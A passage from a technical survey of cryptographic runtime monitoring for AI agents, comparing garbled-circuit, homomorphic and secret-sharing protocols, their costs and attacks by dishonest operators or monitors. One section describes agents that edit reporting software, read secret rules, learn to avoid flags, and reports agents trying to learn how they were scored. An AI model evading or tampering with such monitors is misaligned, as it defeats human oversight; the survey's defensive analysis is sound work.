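Changing a secret limit in the open-specification protocol requires only new oblivious transfers for the initial state, while changing the circuit in the hidden-specification protocol requires a new setup, because the base labels encode the wiring. A change helps only to the extent that the new rule differs from the old one. If every version forbids sending messages after reading records, the operator needs to learn that only once. A limit that jumped between 10 and 60,000 would be hard to learn, but it would also treat identical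 payments differently without a good reason, so the useful range for random changes is narrow.

Frequent changes to the specification also give the Monitor more freedom to spy, because it can choose each specification based on the earlier verdicts, much as a player in Twenty Questions chooses the next question. Any published limits and any cap on the number of verdicts would therefore have to cover the whole series of specifications.

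### Noisy verdicts

Adding random errors to the verdicts can protect both the specification and the data. Differential privacy is the standard measure of this protection for data. *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (Finkbeiner and Scheerer, 2026) applies it to monitors that publish statistics. The monitor receives the data unencrypted, so the noise it adds to the statistics protects people only from those who read them.

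Their definition compares two traces, D and D′, that differ in a single event. A randomised monitor K is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

A small ε means that no single event can change the chance of any output by much. Finkbeiner and Scheerer point out that this can hide one detour in a driver's record but not a daily commute, which consists of many events.

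Statistics can require only modest noise. If a regulator wants the number of customer records that a company's agents read in a month, one read changes the count by 1. Noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is then enough, and at ε = 1 the average error is one record. Finkbeiner and Scheerer tested their method on synthetic reports of how crowded three bus lines were. The noisy averages stayed close to the true ones during the day but varied more at night because there were fewer passengers.

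Repeated outputs need more noise because one event can affect several of them. In another of Finkbeiner and Scheerer's examples, the monitor converts each user's feedback into a rating between 0 and 17. Every day it averages the ratings of the last three days and publishes only the lowest and highest averages so far. One rating counts towards three averages, so their method allows for a total change of 3 × 17 = 51 and scales the noise it adds to the averages accordingly. For longer windows, they need less noise because they add it once to partial sums and reuse those sums in several averages.

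Noise works badly for alarms about single acts. Suppose D′ is a harmless trace and D is the same trace with one forbidden payment added. If the monitor raises a false alarm on D′ with probability 1% and ε = 1, the definition limits the probability of an alarm on D to e × 1%, or about 2.7%. Catching the payment 99% of the time with the same false alarm rate would require an ε of at least ln 99, about 4.6. The payment could then make an alarm 99 times as likely, and the alarm would be useful to the Monitor because it would reveal the payment that the noise was meant to hide.

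The System could add noise to an encrypted verdict by swapping the marks on the two flag labels in randomly chosen rounds. For ε = 1 on a single verdict, it would have to swap them with probability 1/(1 + e), about 27%. Privacy losses add up across verdicts, so if one event could affect ten of them and the total had to stay at ε = 1, each verdict would be limited to ε = 0.1. The System would then have to swap the marks 47.5% of the time, which would make the verdicts little better than coin tosses.

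Noise would also slow down an operator trying to learn the specification. If the operator saw only the noisy verdicts and didn't know which ones were wrong, each verdict would reveal at most 0.16 bits at an error rate of 27%. Finding a 16-bit limit would then take about 100 verdicts on average instead of 16. But the System knows which marks it has swapped, so the Monitor would have to add this noise to its answers itself, and more than a quarter of those answers would be wrong.

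## Whether both sides behave as the protocol assumes

The guarantees of Henzinger and colleagues' protocols hold only if both parties run their programs exactly as written. Karimi's thesis argues that a regulator and a service provider have institutional reasons to do so, which is plausible for a regulator and a bank when the bank's agent is following the rule. Security under this assumption, called semi-honest security, also means that a thief who copies the regulator's stored messages learns no more about the bank's customers than the regulator could. But the operator's incentives change when its agent breaks the rule, which is when the Monitor most needs the protocol to work.

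### A System that garbles the wrong circuit

A dishonest operator can hide every breach by changing one gate. In the customer-service agent's circuit, G5 outputs the flag. Three of its four ciphertexts should contain F¹, the label for a breach, and the fourth should contain F⁰. If the System puts F⁰ in all four, the Monitor reads a flag of 0 in every round. This works even if the specification is hidden, because the System knows which gate produces the flag.

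The privacy proof implies that the Monitor cannot detect when the System fakes a run. The proof's simulator fakes one by putting a single label in all four ciphertexts of each gate, and no efficient test can distinguish the resulting messages from real ones. A dishonest operator can fake a clean run in the same way, so the protocols do not assure the Monitor that its verdicts are correct if the System cheats.

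A dishonest System can also try to learn the Monitor's secrets. Suppose the initial state μ[1] contains a secret payment limit. In the oblivious transfer for one bit of the limit, the System offers a valid label for 0 and a useless string for 1. If the bit is 1, the Monitor cannot open the gates that need this label. If it reports the failure, the operator learns that the bit is 1.

The same attack works on a hidden circuit. The System can corrupt the ciphertexts that a gate needs when its left input is 1, then see whether the Monitor reports a failure. By varying its outputs, the System can gradually work out which of them affect that gate. The random exponents hide the wiring perfectly in the setup messages, but they can't prevent this attack. A Monitor that never answers would reveal nothing, but it would still have to decide what to do about a round it cannot read.

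### A Monitor that ignores the setup rules

With an open specification, the Monitor's only secret choice is the initial state, but that can be enough to spy on the operator, even if the operator has studied the public circuit and found it harmless. The agent's rule should start at μ[1] = 0. If the Monitor secretly starts it at 1, the state stays at 1, because nextstate = μ OR a. The flag, e AND μ, then equals e. In the earlier run of four rounds, the Monitor would receive the flags 1, 0, 0 and 1, which show exactly when the agent wrote to outsiders.

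The ideal setting allows this too, because the Monitor gives μ[1] to the third party privately. If the initial state is supposed to be public, the System should send the labels for that state directly and skip the oblivious transfer.

With a hidden specification, a Monitor that knows the discrete logarithms of the base labels can read the whole trace, as explained earlier. Letting the System choose the outgoing base labels prevents that, but a dishonest Monitor could still connect one incoming wire to two outgoing wires. From the base labels of a and e, it would compute

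v = (g_a · g_e)ᵗ

and send v as the base label of an incoming wire. The System would turn v into two keys, v^α₀ and v^α₁. In each round, the Monitor would multiply the labels it received for a and e and raise the product to the power t. The result is one of the two keys if a = e, and neither of them if the bits differ. The Monitor could therefore tell whether the bits were equal by trying to open the gate. With more gates it could compare many pairs of bits in a single round, although the ideal setting allows it only one bit.

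Liu and colleagues, whose design Henzinger and colleagues adapted, block both attacks in the version of their protocol that guards against a malicious function owner. The party with the private data chooses the outgoing base labels. The function's owner encrypts them in the order of its wiring, raises each to a secret exponent while it is still encrypted, and helps the other party decrypt the results. The owner also proves in zero knowledge that each incoming base label comes from exactly one outgoing base label. This proof of valid wiring needs less than 1/56 of the communication and less than 36% of the computation of an earlier general method.

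A dishonest Monitor could also stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. In Henzinger and colleagues' protocols, the Monitor receives both flag labels, so showing the System one of them doesn't prove that the computation produced it. In Liu and colleagues' protocols, when the party with the data is meant to learn the result, the other party returns the output labels it found, and the first party checks them. A monitoring protocol could use the same check if the System sent marked hashes of the two flag labels instead of the labels themselves. The Monitor could still recognise the label it found, but it would have to return F¹ to stop the agent. It could no longer invent a flag, though it could still choose an unreasonable secret rule.

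### Catching cheats with a known probability

Cryptographers call a party malicious if it may deviate from its program in any way. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, introduced a weaker opponent, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They had in mind companies and institutions that cannot risk the embarrassment and bad press. They define cheating as achieving something that would be impossible in the ideal setting.

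A protocol's deterrence factor ε is the minimum probability that the honest party detects an attempt to cheat. If a party follows a strategy that cheats successfully with probability p, the honest party detects the cheating with probability at least ε · p. The definition still allows a party that cheats undetected to learn the other side's secrets or falsify the result.

The protocol itself must contain the checks, because suspicious behaviour may prove nothing in a single run. Aumann and Lindell give the example of a party that should send a random bit but always sends 1. An honest party would also send 1 half the time.

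To let the other party catch a wrongly garbled circuit, the garbling party prepares ℓ copies. The other party randomly picks all but one to be opened, checks those, and evaluates the remaining copy. A single bad copy goes undetected only if it is the one left unopened, which happens with probability 1/ℓ.

They also defend against the attack on the oblivious transfer. The evaluating party splits each of its input bits into m random bits whose sum, modulo 2, is the original bit, and obtains a label for each of them. Spoiling one transfer now reveals nothing about the original bit. To learn about that bit, the cheat has to spoil all m transfers, and then it escapes detection with probability at most 2^(−m+1). Together, the two checks give

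ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(−m+1)).

This is (2/3) · (3/4) = 1/2 with ℓ = m = 3, and about 0.9 with ℓ = m = 10. Sending the garbled circuits takes ℓ times as much communication, and each input bit needs m oblivious transfers.

Liu and colleagues reduce the overhead for hidden functions. The garbling party derives all the random choices for each copy from a short seed. The other party obtains all but one of the seeds by oblivious transfer, so the garbling party doesn't know which copy will go unchecked. The checking party rebuilds the copies it checks from their seeds, so the garbling party doesn't have to send them. At a deterrence factor of 50%, the computation is about 2.6 times that of the semi-honest version, and the communication is almost the same. These checks work even when the specification is hidden, because the Monitor only has to confirm that the System garbled each NAND gate correctly.

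A regulator that catches an operator cheating also needs evidence that it can show to others. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) notes that the honest party in the original covert model cannot prove the cheating to anyone else, which rules the model out for many practical uses. In Liu and colleagues' protocol, the garbling party signs its messages before it learns which copies the other side has checked. If one of those copies is wrong, the signed messages form a certificate that anyone can verify. The design prevents a dishonest Monitor from producing a valid certificate against an honest System.

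Adding these checks to Henzinger and colleagues' protocols would take more than sending extra copies, because the protocols carry a secret state from round to round. The Monitor sees both labels of every wire in a copy it opens. If that copy used the state labels from the previous round, the Monitor could compare them with the label it already held and read the secret state. The opened copies would therefore need different state labels, and the protocol would need another way to carry the state into the unopened copy. Aumann and Lindell's construction covers a single computation, but they note that a modified circuit can handle several stages.

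Henzinger and colleagues leave covert security to future work. The later protocol by Karimi and colleagues, which splits the Monitor among several computers, still assumes that every computer follows its program. The split protects the operator's data if some of those computers secretly pool the information they hold, but it doesn't protect the Monitor from a System that cheats.

### One cheat or fifty

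Henzinger and colleagues argue that covert security would suit monitoring because the parties interact repeatedly, so the chance of catching a cheat approaches certainty. If the Monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching a cheat in each round, its chance of catching at least one cheat in 50 rounds of cheating is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

This argument works for an operator whose software cheats all the time, but hiding one serious breach may take only one cheat. In the agent's run, the System could falsify the flag in round 4 and be honest in every other round, and the Monitor would then have a 10% chance of catching it. A specification that remembers past breaches doesn't solve this, because the System could also erase the breach from the specification state when it garbles round 4.

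A low detection rate can still deter a single cheat if the penalty is high enough. The last column of the table shows the penalty needed to outweigh a gain of $1 million, assuming the operator cares only about expected profit and gains nothing if the Monitor catches it.

| Chance of detection per cheat | Chance of detection over 10 cheats | Chance of detection over 50 cheats | Penalty needed to deter one cheat |
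|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | $9 million |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | $1 million |
| 90% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | $0.11 million |

If one breach could do great damage, the Monitor therefore needs a high detection rate in every round, however many rounds there are.

### Security against malicious parties

A protocol with full malicious security gives a cheater only a negligible chance of success, so it doesn't depend on how much the cheater fears being caught. In 2010 this took a great deal of computation or communication. Aumann and Lindell compared their protocol with two maliciously secure ones, one that needed public-key operations for every gate and another whose communication grew in proportion to a security parameter of at least 680. Their own protocol needed three copies of the circuit for a 50% chance of catching a cheater.

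Protocols have become more efficient since then, including those for hidden functions. Before Liu and colleagues' work in 2022, the only fully secure protocol whose overhead grew in proportion to circuit size needed as many rounds of communication as the circuit had gates. For Henzinger and colleagues' test specification of 7,127 gates, one verdict would take thousands of rounds. Liu and colleagues reduced the number of rounds to a constant, although they rely on existing techniques to protect against a malicious garbling party. Monitoring protocols based on homomorphic encryption already tolerate a malicious System, but they give the verdict to the System instead of the Monitor.

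Even full malicious security can't force a party to continue. In the standard ideal model, as Aumann and Lindell describe it, a malicious party may abort at any time, because two-party protocols can't prevent this in general. An operator whose agent has just broken the rule could therefore stop sending messages and blame the network. The Monitor needs a policy for this, such as treating a long silence as a breach.

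### False reports

In the same ideal model, a malicious party can replace its real input with another of the same length. The trusted third party would also accept false reports, so they don't count as cheating in Aumann and Lindell's sense.

This greatly limits what stronger protocols can achieve by themselves. An operator doesn't need to garble a false circuit if it can garble the true one and report (0, 0) in every round. Covert or malicious security helps the Monitor catch a dishonest operator only if something else ensures that the reported outputs are true.

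One remedy is for an independent source to sign the outputs. A payment network, for example, could sign a record of each payment the agent makes. The Monitor isn't allowed to see these records, so it can't check the signatures in the usual way. The check would have to happen inside the garbled circuit, which would add many thousands of gates, or in a separate zero-knowledge proof.

The source could instead supply the labels. For the bit e, the System would give the company's outside email provider both E⁰ and E¹, and the provider would send the Monitor the one that matched what the agent had done. The Monitor would learn no more than before, and the operator could no longer misreport e. The System could still swap the two labels, so this would still need the checks on garbling. It also wouldn't help with a if the customer records are in the operator's own database, because the operator controls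 that source.

Signatures also don't show that a report is complete. An operator could pass on nine genuine records and leave out a tenth. If the source numbers its records consecutively, a missing number can reveal the omission, but this only covers actions that go through that source.

Attested logging is more practical when the operator owns the tools. A small program in a trusted execution environment (a sealed processor region) would sit between the agent and its tools, set a and e, and sign the result. Duddu and He's 2026 prototype already runs a language model in such an environment, and a logging program is much simpler. Attestation shows which program ran, but the operator could still run a second agent that bypasses the logging program. Keeping the passwords for the database and the mail server only inside the sealed region would prevent this, because no agent could then use those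 tools without going through the program. The region wouldn't need to contain the specification, so the Monitor's secret wouldn't depend on the hardware.

The operator can also prove that an output came from a particular model. It publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and attaches to each output a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it from a given input. Generating such a proof takes far more computation than running the model. The proof would stop an operator from passing off a safer model's answers as those of the model under review. But it wouldn't show that the input was real, or that the software carried out the tool call in the output and no others. Evidence from the tools is therefore more useful for rules about an agent's actions.

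Neither Henzinger and colleagues' protocols nor the 2026 protocol by Karimi and colleagues includes any of these remedies. Both take the System's outputs as given.

### When the System runs an AI agent

The definitions assume that the operator, not the language model, is semi-honest, because the model takes no part in the protocol. The theorems hold for every sequence of outputs, including those of a model that is trying to deceive its users. The Monitor still gets the right verdicts on a deceptive agent's tool calls if the operator's software reports them truthfully.

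This changes if the agent can alter that software. A coding agent with access to the operator's servers might edit the program that sets a and e, or the one that garbles the circuit. The System would then be malicious even if everyone at the company was honest. Covert security would also deter less, because it relies on a cheat's fear of being caught, and a fine on the company might not influence the model at all. The operator must therefore keep the reporting software and its keys on machines that the agent cannot change.

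A hidden specification also needs protection outside the protocol, which hides the rule only in the messages between the System and the Monitor. The Monitor's staff have to write the rule down, and an agent with access to their files could read it. Emails about a disputed flag might reveal part of it. If the Monitor publishes its old specifications, later models may be trained on them and could then guess the current rule if it is similar.

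A model could learn to avoid flags without anyone reading the rule if the operator trains it by trial and error and counts every "terminate" as a failure.

Such attempts are a realistic concern. METR found in August 2026 that AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation had tried to find out how they were scored. A Monitor that depends on secrecy should keep its specification on machines that no agent of either party can reach. It can also require the operator to keep verdicts out of the agent's training, but the protocol gives it no way to check that the operator complies.

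## What it costs to replace the third party, and how large a specification can be

A trusted third party could apply the rule about customer records almost instantly on an ordinary computer, because the rule has only five gates. Without that party, a check can take from a few milliseconds to hours, depending on the size of the specification, the kind of cryptography, and whether the operator is willing to trust several organisations not to pool what they know.

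### Garbled circuits, round by round

Henzinger and colleagues timed their two protocols on a laptop with an Intel Core i5 processor and 16 GB of memory. The System and the Monitor ran as separate programs on the same machine, so the times do not include network delays.

The main test specification is for an office building with ten doors and two types of employee, A and B. In each round, every door reports how many people of each type went in and out, for a total of 640 bits of observable output. The specification stores the number of each type inside as a 16-bit count and raises the flag if there are fewer As than Bs. It compiles into 7,127 NAND gates. With 1,024-bit group elements, the hidden-specification protocol took 18.94 seconds per round. Three small specifications, with 89 to 146 gates, took 0.23 to 0.30 seconds.

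Exponentiation takes most of this time. For each gate, the System raises three base labels to two exponents each, and the Monitor raises two labels to its own secret exponents. That makes eight exponentiations per gate, or about 57,000 for the access-control specification, each taking roughly a third of a millisecond.

Longer group elements are safer but slower. US government standards have required at least 2,048 bits for about a decade, and Karimi's thesis puts the security of that size at about 112 bits, so an attack would take around 2¹¹² steps. The thesis gives the times for longer elements only in a chart. With textbook arithmetic, the time for one exponentiation grows with the cube of the length, and faster multiplication methods reduce this somewhat. In the chart, a version of the specification with 42,145 gates took less than 2,500 seconds per round at 3,072 bits, which scales to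 an upper limit of about 420 seconds for the smaller circuit. The first time in this table is a measurement, and the others are estimates on that basis. The message sizes are calculated from the format that the thesis describes.

| Length of group elements | Time per round, 7,127 gates | Message per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 19 seconds | 10 MB |
| 2,048 bits | about 2 minutes | 17 MB |
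| 3,072 bits | 5 to 7 minutes | 25 MB |

The prototype writes its messages as text, and Karimi estimates that a binary format would halve their size. Switching to a group of points on an elliptic curve would help much more. The protocol relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which cryptographers believe also holds in suitable groups of this kind. Elements of about 256 bits in these groups offer more security than 2,048-bit numbers, and an exponentiation usually takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. The access-control check would then take perhaps five seconds, with messages of 1 to 2 MB.

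The open-specification protocol needs no exponentiation after the setup. In Karimi's chart, a round with 42,145 gates took less than 45 seconds even with 4,096-bit labels, though 128 or 256 bits would be enough for random strings. The System may also use gates other than NAND, which halved the size of the test circuits on average.

Henzinger and colleagues conclude that their protocols are feasible for circuits of around 100,000 gates. For the hidden-specification protocol, this holds only if rounds are long enough. At the speed they measured, 100,000 gates would take about four and a half minutes at 1,024 bits, half an hour at 2,048 bits and more than an hour at 3,072 bits. A bank that reports once a day could wait that long, but an agent that makes a tool call every few seconds could not. More processor cores would shorten the wait, since the System can garble many gates at once.

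The number of outputs affects the time per round much less than the number of gates does. When Henzinger and colleagues added thousands of bits from internal doors that the rule ignored, each round took only slightly longer. A small secret rule is therefore practical even for a system with a very large output.

### Calculating on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, a server without the key can turn the encryptions of two bits into an encryption of their AND. Fully homomorphic encryption allows any calculation on encrypted data. Every ciphertext contains a little random noise for security, and each operation adds more. If the noise grows too large, decryption gives the wrong answer, so the server must regularly reduce it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

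Banno and colleagues use this to run a finite automaton on encrypted data. The System encrypts each output bit and keeps the key. The Monitor, which they call the server, feeds the encrypted bits into its automaton and sends back an encrypted verdict, which the System decrypts.

The basic operation is an encrypted choice, CMux(d, x, y). It takes an encrypted bit d and two ciphertexts, x and y, and returns an encryption of the plaintext of x if d encrypts 1, or of y if d encrypts 0. The server cannot tell which of the two was chosen.

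Suppose the whole trace is available, and let vᵢ(q) be an encrypted bit that is 1 if an automaton in state q after input i would end in a breach. After the last input, the server knows these values for every state, because they only say whether q is itself a breach. It then works backwards:

vᵢ₋₁(q) = CMux(dᵢ, vᵢ(q₁), vᵢ(q₀))

Here dᵢ is the encrypted input bit, and q₁ and q₀ are the states that follow q when the bit is 1 and 0, respectively. The value for the initial state at the beginning of the trace is the encrypted verdict.

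A live monitor cannot begin with the last input. Banno and colleagues give two solutions. The first is to reverse the automaton, which lets the server read the inputs in order but can increase the number of states exponentially. The second is to process the inputs in blocks. The server works backwards through each block for every state the automaton might have been in at the start of the block, then uses its encrypted record of the actual state to select the right result.

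Both methods become slow when the automaton is large. An ordinary program follows only one path through an automaton. Here the data's path is hidden from the server, so the server has to do the calculation for every state the automaton could be in.

A circuit avoids this because it stores its memory in binary. Counting up to 500 takes 500 states in an automaton but only nine bits in a circuit. The two 16-bit counts in the access-control specification take 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion states. Henzinger and colleagues ran some of Banno and colleagues' specifications through their own protocol for comparison:

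| Specification | Gates | Hidden-specification protocol, 1,024 bits | Automaton states | Homomorphic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of 1s, modulo 500 | 146 | 0.30 s | 500 | 0.002 s |
| A blood glucose rule | 89 | 0.23 s | 7,026 | 0.049 s |
| Another blood glucose rule | 118 | 0.24 s | 11,126 | 0.182 s |
| Access control | 7,127 | 18.94 s | at least 2³² | 10 hours (estimate) |

For the three small specifications, the homomorphic method is faster, although Banno and colleagues used a server with 32 cores and Henzinger and colleagues used a laptop. The 10 hours are an extrapolation. Reversing the automaton for the last glucose rule gave 2,885,376 states, and each input then took about 24 seconds, or 8.3 microseconds per state. At that rate, 2³² states take 9.9 hours. (Karimi's thesis says in one place that the work grows with the square of the number of states, but Banno and colleagues'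 own analysis of the block method makes it proportional to the number.)

This estimate is rough. The access-control rule depends only on the difference between the two counts, so a carefully designed automaton could need far fewer states. But Banno and colleagues' automata read one bit at a time, and each round of the building's data has 640 bits. The earlier rule for a parallel program's locks is a clearer case. With 300 locks, it needs only 300 bits of memory in a circuit but at least 2³⁰⁰ states in an automaton. Henzinger and colleagues estimate that one input would take a million years, while the arithmetic used for access control gives about 10⁷⁷ years.

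### Who learns what in the homomorphic designs

These designs hide the specification from the System, and they reveal less about its size than Henzinger and colleagues' protocol does. A comparison in Karimi's thesis marks them as not hiding the specification, but *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* lists both its own design and Banno and colleagues' as keeping it secret. Banno and colleagues' paper confirms this, since one of its three stated goals is that the client must not know which property the server is monitoring, and the design hides even the number of states. The server, which is the Monitor, does know the specification.

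Only the System can read the verdict, which suits a patient who wants a warning about their blood sugar but not a regulator. Henzinger and colleagues write that nobody could modify the design to inform the Monitor without revealing the data. That claim is too strong for semi-honest parties, because the System could decrypt each verdict and send it back. Both would then know it, but a dishonest operator could answer 0 every time.

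The 2024 design extends the method to arithmetic. Banno and colleagues' encryption scheme is good at logic but takes more than a few seconds to multiply two 16-bit numbers. Another scheme, CKKS, adds and multiplies quickly but cannot make comparisons. The 2024 design calculates with CKKS, then converts the result into an encrypted yes or no for the automaton. It can check, for example, whether a car keeps a safe distance that depends on the speeds of two cars.

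In one of its examples, the cars encrypt their data with a public key, and a digital road sign holds the private key and displays the warning. Someone other than the System can therefore receive the verdict. For an AI agent, a regulator could run the automaton while an auditor held the key and read the verdicts. But the auditor could decrypt all the encrypted outputs if the regulator passed them on. The operator would therefore have to trust the two not to cooperate.

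### A score instead of a verdict

Koll and colleagues use garbled circuits to calculate how well a trace satisfies a rule, as well as whether it does. They write their rules in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about numbers that change over time, such as "the speed stays below 50 for the next ten seconds". The score, called robustness, follows from the form of the rule:

- The score of "x is at least v" is x − v.
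- The score of "not P" is minus the score of P.
- The score of "P and Q" is the smaller of their two scores, and the score of "P or Q" is the larger.
- The score of "always P" is the lowest score of P in the period, and the score of "eventually P" is the highest.

The score is useful in testing because an engineer can keep changing the inputs in whichever direction lowers it. A negative score indicates a fault.

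But both sides learn the score, and it can reveal far more than a one-bit verdict. Suppose the secret rule is that every payment must be at most 1,000, and an agent pays 200, 940 and 600. The margins are 800, 60 and 400, and the score is the smallest of these, 60. The Monitor knows the limit, so it can calculate that the largest payment was 940. The operator knows its largest payment, so if it suspects that the rule is a payment limit, it can calculate from this one score that the limit is 1,000. With one-bit verdicts, finding a 16-bit limit took 16 payments. The protocol's definition of security permits such inferences from the score. For monitoring an AI agent, it would be safer to output only whether the score is positive.

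The Monitor enters its rule into the public circuit as secret data, and the parties must fix the maximum length of the trace in advance. The calculation fills in a table with a row for each time step and a column for each part of the formula. It starts at the end of the trace, so it cannot begin until the trace is complete.

Koll and colleagues built 16 circuits, for traces of 10 to 500 steps and formulas of depth 3 or 4, and ran them on a machine with a 16-core processor and 50 GB of memory. A trace of 10 steps with a formula of depth 3 took about one second. The circuit for 200 steps and depth 4 has more than two million wires. Koll and colleagues consider the method practical for most testing with traces of up to 200 steps, and for live monitoring with traces of up to about 50. Traces of 500 steps need about 1 GB of memory, which a small embedded device might have. Generating the largest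 circuits took nearly a week, but the parties only have to do this once.

Koll and colleagues describe the growth in running time as exponential, but their account of the algorithm suggests that it is polynomial for a fixed formula. The number of gates grows in proportion to the length of the trace, and the number of clock cycles grows at most with the square of that length, so the total work should grow at most with the cube. The number of cycles also depends on the formula, so an operator who timed the calculation could learn something about the secret rule. To prevent this, they recommend always running a fixed number of cycles.

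### Splitting the Monitor

Karimi and colleagues avoid most of the resource-intensive cryptography by dividing the Monitor among several computers. The System uses a technique called secret sharing to split each output into random-looking pieces, and sends one piece to each computer. The computers then apply the rule to the pieces without reassembling the output.

Adi Shamir invented the version used in their experiments. To share the number 5 among three computers, the System picks a random line that has height 5 at zero, such as 5 + 3z. Computer 1 gets the height at z = 1, which is 8, and computers 2 and 3 get 11 and 14. (Real systems do this arithmetic in a finite field, where the shares can be uniformly random.) A computer learns nothing about the secret from its own point, because a line through that point can have any height at zero, but any two computers can combine their points to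 find the line and therefore the secret.

The computers can add two shared numbers without communicating. If the System shares the number 4 with the line 4 + 2z, the three shares are 6, 8 and 10. Each computer adds its two shares, giving 14, 19 and 24. These points lie on the line 9 + 5z, whose height at zero is 9, the sum of 5 and 4.

Multiplication is harder. The products of the shares are 48, 88 and 140, and they lie on a parabola whose height at zero is 20. Three points are just enough to determine a parabola:

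3 · 48 − 3 · 88 + 140 = 20

To continue, the computers have to exchange messages that turn the parabola back into a line. They also have to exchange messages to compare numbers, because they first have to convert the shared numbers into shared bits. The specification state stays in shared form from round to round, and the computers reconstruct only the flag.

For the ten-door building, this design took 0.07 seconds per round and used 0.013 MB of data. With 1,000 doors, it took 0.18 seconds and used 0.58 MB. The rule for 300 locks took 0.43 seconds, and the one for 1,000 locks took 1.27 seconds, because locks require many more operations on single bits. In another test, checking whether a car stayed inside an expanding sphere took 0.06 seconds in four dimensions and 0.18 seconds in 1,024.

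The split Monitor was about 270 times faster than the 1,024-bit hidden-specification protocol for ten doors and 46 times faster for 300 locks. Karimi and colleagues attribute the hidden-specification protocol's 18 seconds to 1,536-bit elements, but Henzinger and colleagues measured that time with 1,024-bit elements. The gap would be wider if both protocols were equally secure.

Replacing the third party requires the operator to trust the computers not to pool their shares. According to the abstract, only one computer has to be honest, but the text requires an honest majority. The experiments used three computers and assumed that no two collude, which amounts to an honest majority. The majority is needed because of the multiplication step. To protect a secret against two colluding computers, the System would have to hide it in a random parabola instead of a line. The product of two parabolas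 is a curve of degree four, which takes five points to determine, and there are only three computers. Other forms of secret sharing can multiply with only one honest computer, but they need more demanding preparation.

The computers would therefore have to belong to organisations with little reason to cooperate against the operator, such as a regulator, an independent auditor and a university. If no two of them ever combine their shares, the data stays secret whatever computing power they have. The hidden-specification protocol cannot offer this, since a quantum computer could decrypt its stored messages. (An eavesdropper who recorded the connections to two of the computers is another matter, because the prototype protects those connections with ordinary encryption.)

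Each of the Monitor's computers also holds the specification, which the operator doesn't know. Splitting the Monitor among three organisations therefore protects the operator's data but makes a secret specification less secure, because any of the three might leak it.

| Design | Who knows the specification | Who learns the result | What the parties must trust | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
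| Henzinger and colleagues, open | both sides | the Monitor | both sides follow the protocol | under 45 s for 42,145 gates |
| Henzinger and colleagues, hidden | the Monitor | the Monitor | both sides follow the protocol | 18.94 s for access control |
| Koll and colleagues | the Monitor | both sides, as a score | both sides follow the protocol | about 1 s for 10 steps |
| Banno and colleagues | the Monitor | the System | the Monitor follows the protocol | 0.002 s for 500 states |
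| Karimi and colleagues | all the Monitor's computers | both sides | everyone follows the protocol, and no two of the three computers collude | 0.07 s for access control |

Only the hidden-specification protocol keeps both the rule and the verdict secret from everyone but the Monitor. If the Monitor intends to stop the agent at the first breach, this advantage largely disappears, because stopping the agent reveals the verdict to the operator. The split Monitor is then the better choice for anyone who can find three suitable organisations.

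### When the check is a neural network

Developers normally use another neural network, rather than rules of this kind, for many checks on AI systems, such as whether a conversation is about building a weapon or whether an agent is deceiving its user. Such a network is far too large for the circuit-based protocols.

A textbook circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 600 NAND gates, so a budget of 100,000 gates allows about 170 multiplications. A small language model with a billion parameters needs roughly a billion multiplications for every token it processes, or about 600 billion gates. Fixing the model's weights in the circuit would save some of these gates, but the circuit would still far exceed the budget.

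Secret sharing works better because it handles a multiplication as one operation instead of hundreds of gates. *CRYPTGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021) ran image classifiers on data secret-shared among three servers, assuming that no two servers collude. The whole calculation ran on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that made ordinary deep learning practical. Garbled circuits are less suited to GPUs, which work best when they apply simple operations to large blocks of numbers.

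Tan and colleagues classified an image with AlexNet, a network from 2012, in 1.5 seconds. ResNet-152, which has about 60 million parameters, took just over 25 seconds, or 13.2 seconds per image in batches of eight. Even at these five-year-old speeds, a split Monitor could apply a medium-sized classifier to a monthly sample of an operator's data. Each server held only a share of the network's weights, so none of them knew the weights. A split Monitor could hide its specification from its own computers in the same way, although they would still know the network's general structure.

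Language models still take much longer, with Duddu and He citing hundreds of seconds per token. A monitor that answers only "yes" or "no" produces just one token, but it must first process the entire conversation. Sealed hardware is therefore the practical option for now when a check requires a language model.

### Rules for AI agents that fit

Limits, counts and rules about the order of actions fit easily. The next table gives approximate sizes for five such rules and the estimated time that the hidden-specification prototype would need at 2,048 bits, based on 17 milliseconds per gate. The last row gives the size of Henzinger and colleagues' circuit for 1,000 locks, which also keeps one bit of memory for each item.

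| Rule | Gates | Time per round |
|---|---|---|
| No outside messages after reading a customer record | 5 | 0.1 s |
| No more than a fixed number of outside messages per day | about 150 | 3 s |
| No payment above a secret 32-bit limit | about 300 | 5 s |
| Total payments below a fixed amount | about 400 | 7 s |
| No action on any of 1,000 accounts without earlier approval | about 19,000 | 5 to 7 minutes |

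An agent could wait a tenth of a second before each tool call. Five seconds might be acceptable before a payment, but not each time the agent opens a file. For the last rule, the operator would have to report in batches or accept a split Monitor, which handled 1,000 locks in 1.27 seconds. Using elliptic curves should also reduce all these times considerably.

A simple scoring rule also fits. The Monitor could give a secret weight to each warning sign, such as a new payee, an unusual hour or a large attachment, and raise the flag when the total passes a threshold. Each yes-or-no sign requires one addition, which takes about 144 gates for 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 gates are enough for almost 700 signs. A split Monitor needs even less work, because its computers have the weights and can calculate the weighted sum without exchanging messages, so they need only one comparison after it. The access-control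 test with 1,000 doors had the same form, with 4,000 numbers to add in each round.

Rules about text quickly reach the size limit on specifications. Searching a 600-character message for one secret eight-letter word takes roughly 80,000 gates, and recognising a paraphrase is infeasible.

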